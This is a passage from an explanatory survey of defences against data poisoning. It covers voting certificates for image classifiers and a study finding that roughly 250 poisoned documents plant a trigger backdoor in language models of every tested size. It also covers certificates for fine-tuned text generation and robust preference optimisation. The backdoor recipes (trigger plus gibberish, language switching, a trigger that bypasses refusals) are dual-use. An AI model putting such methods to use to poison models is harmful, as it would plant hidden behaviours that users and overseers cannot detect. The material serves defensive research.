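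Splitting the data can help even when the attacker exceeds the certified budget. Wang and Feizi put a black 16-by-16 patch on 32 training images and gave them a false label. The patch produced that label on 70% of test images with a single model, but on only 23% with 16 voters. Each voter had about two of the poisons, too few to learn the trigger reliably. With 384 poisons, or 24 per voter, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time. These results are for one simple backdoor and don't prove anything about others.

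### Shared features and distilled votes

A defender can further reduce the computation each voter needs by sharing most of the network. In semi-supervised DPA, all the voters use the same encoder, and on CIFAR-10 each voter is only a linear model on top of it. A prediction then requires running the encoder once and 1,000 linear models on its output, which takes far less computation than running 1,000 full networks.

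Levine and Feizi chose SimCLR partly because it reduces the computation each voter needs. Many semi-supervised methods mix labelled and unlabelled pictures throughout training, so every voter would have to process the whole training set. SimCLR uses the unlabelled pictures only once, to train the encoder. After that, each of 1,000 voters took 0.33 minutes to train, about the same as in ordinary DPA, and the vote was 89% accurate, compared with 45% for ordinary DPA. However, the defender has to trust the pictures that train the encoder, or whoever collected them if the encoder comes from a public model.

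Distillation would let the defender deploy one network instead of many. The defender would use the models' vote to label a separate set of pictures, then train a single "student" network on those labels. Suppose the attacker can't alter these pictures and the student's training is deterministic. If every label has a certified radius of at least r, no attack within r can change any of the labels. Training would then produce exactly the same student, so all its predictions would be certified for r.

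In practice, some labels will have a small radius or none. At a budget of ten, the 50-model vote on CIFAR-10 gives a correct and certified answer for 46% of test pictures. If the defender distils such a vote into a student model using 50,000 similar pictures, many thousands of labels will have no guarantee, and the attacker might change enough of them to alter the student. Deleting the uncertified labels doesn't repair the proof, because poisons can also affect which labels pass the certification check.

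A two-stage proof could still work. The defender would first use a collective certificate to bound how many of the labels one attack can change, then train the student with a defence against at least that many flipped labels. But the defences with the largest guarantees against flipped labels use votes or linear models, so the defender might end up with another ensemble or a student too simple for the task.

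### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

During pretraining, large language models learn from far more data than any image classifier discussed so far, and most of it comes from the public web. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of this data, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model.

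They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. For each size, they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and three random seeds for each combination gave 72 models.

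The attack was a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poison contained the beginning of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the model's text, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

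Inserting 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size, with increases above 200 by the end of training, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though that model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

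Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The attack's success depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Adding more clean data again made little difference to the attack's success.

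The attack needed more poisoned documents when many of them were packed into the same batch. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The required number hardly grew with model size, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the gibberish attack is simpler than many that an attacker might want. The evidence therefore doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for every goal or model.

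If this pattern continues, stating a budget as a fraction can be very misleading. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training text is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Someone who assumed that an attack needs this share would overestimate the number of documents required by a factor of about 600, and the error would grow with the size of the training set. Certificates that count examples avoid this problem, but the relevant radius is in the hundreds of examples.

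In theory, defence is most promising when the number of poisoned examples is fixed, because their share shrinks as the dataset grows. Gao and colleagues' result on targeted attacks and the Lethal Dose Conjecture both allow for a defence in that case. The models in these experiments had no such defence, so their failure is consistent with the theory and shows that adding clean data is not enough by itself.

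### Certificates for language models

The closest thing to a certificate for a language model covers post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extend voting from single labels to generated text in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. They split the fine-tuning data into separate parts, fine-tune one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. They note earlier certificates for related problems such as text classification, but none for generating text.

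Voting is harder for text because each token depends on the ones before it. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine are unchanged. Small changes in wording are also common and usually harmless, so a guarantee that nothing changes may be stricter than necessary. Ghitu and Wicker therefore call an answer stable if no attack within the budget can change any token, and valid if no such attack can produce an output from a specified harmful set.

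Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of an answer. Seven vote for "You", six for "To", five for "First", and two for other words. One poison could put "To" ahead of "You", so the first word has no stability certificate. Now suppose the attacker wants the word "Mix", which has no votes. Five poisons could give it five votes but could not push all three leading words below five. If "Mix" loses ties, the attacker needs a sixth poison, so the validity certificate covers five. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes this number by taking votes from the leading words first.

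A whole answer is only as stable as its least stable token, because changing one token is enough to break the guarantee. To produce a harmful phrase, the attacker has to win the vote at every token, so the phrase takes at least as much poisoning as its hardest token.

The largest preference experiments trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on 20 parts of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements about which of two answers is better. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. With 20 voters, a stability certificate can cover at most nine changes. Ghitu and Wicker report certified stability for the first eight tokens of an answer. For up to nine changes, they certified validity in over 90% of cases for more than 20 tokens. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, gave considerably stronger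 certificates than DPO.

Certificates also cover an assistant's calls to software tools when the attacker can change up to 0.5% of the data. An attacker who controls more than half of the voters can force any output, so a certificate for 0.5% is possible only if each voter has at most about 100 training examples.

The main drawback is again slower prediction, since every voter has to run for every token. Ghitu and Wicker describe this delay as an open problem. Certifying a whole phrase at once is faster but can give a weaker guarantee. Fine-tuning only part of each model also reduces the delay, but it weakened the certificates. In separate tests with real backdoors, splitting the data and voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

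Another recent defence for preference data, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), considers an attacker who swaps which answer people preferred. Its starting point is that a flip shifts the gradient for that pair by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. To see why, write h for how much more strongly the model favours the preferred answer than a reference model does. The DPO loss is −ln s(βh), where s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is a constant. Flipping the pair changes h to −h, and the two gradients differ by exactly

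β∇h.

If h is linear in the parameters, ∇h is fixed, so the learner can work out each pair's potential influence before training, but in a deep network ∇h changes as the model learns. The proposed method, Trim-K Robust-DPO, removes the K pairs with the highest impact and trains on the rest. A gentler version keeps them but reduces their weight. Neither is designed for an attacker who rewrites the answers and leaves the preferences correct, which is the closest equivalent of a clean-label attack on preference data.

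Searches for 2025 and 2026 certificates covering fine-tuning and preference data found none for pretraining a large language model. Ghitu and Wicker's certificate can't cover pretraining because all the voters start from the same pretrained model, so if that model contains a backdoor, every voter may have it.

In principle, a defender could split the pretraining data among separate models and have them vote. Certifying against 250 inserted documents would require at least 500 models, even if their votes were unanimous. If the 260 billion tokens used for the 13-billion-parameter model were divided among 500 models, each would get 520 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model with 26 million parameters, a five-hundredth of the original size.
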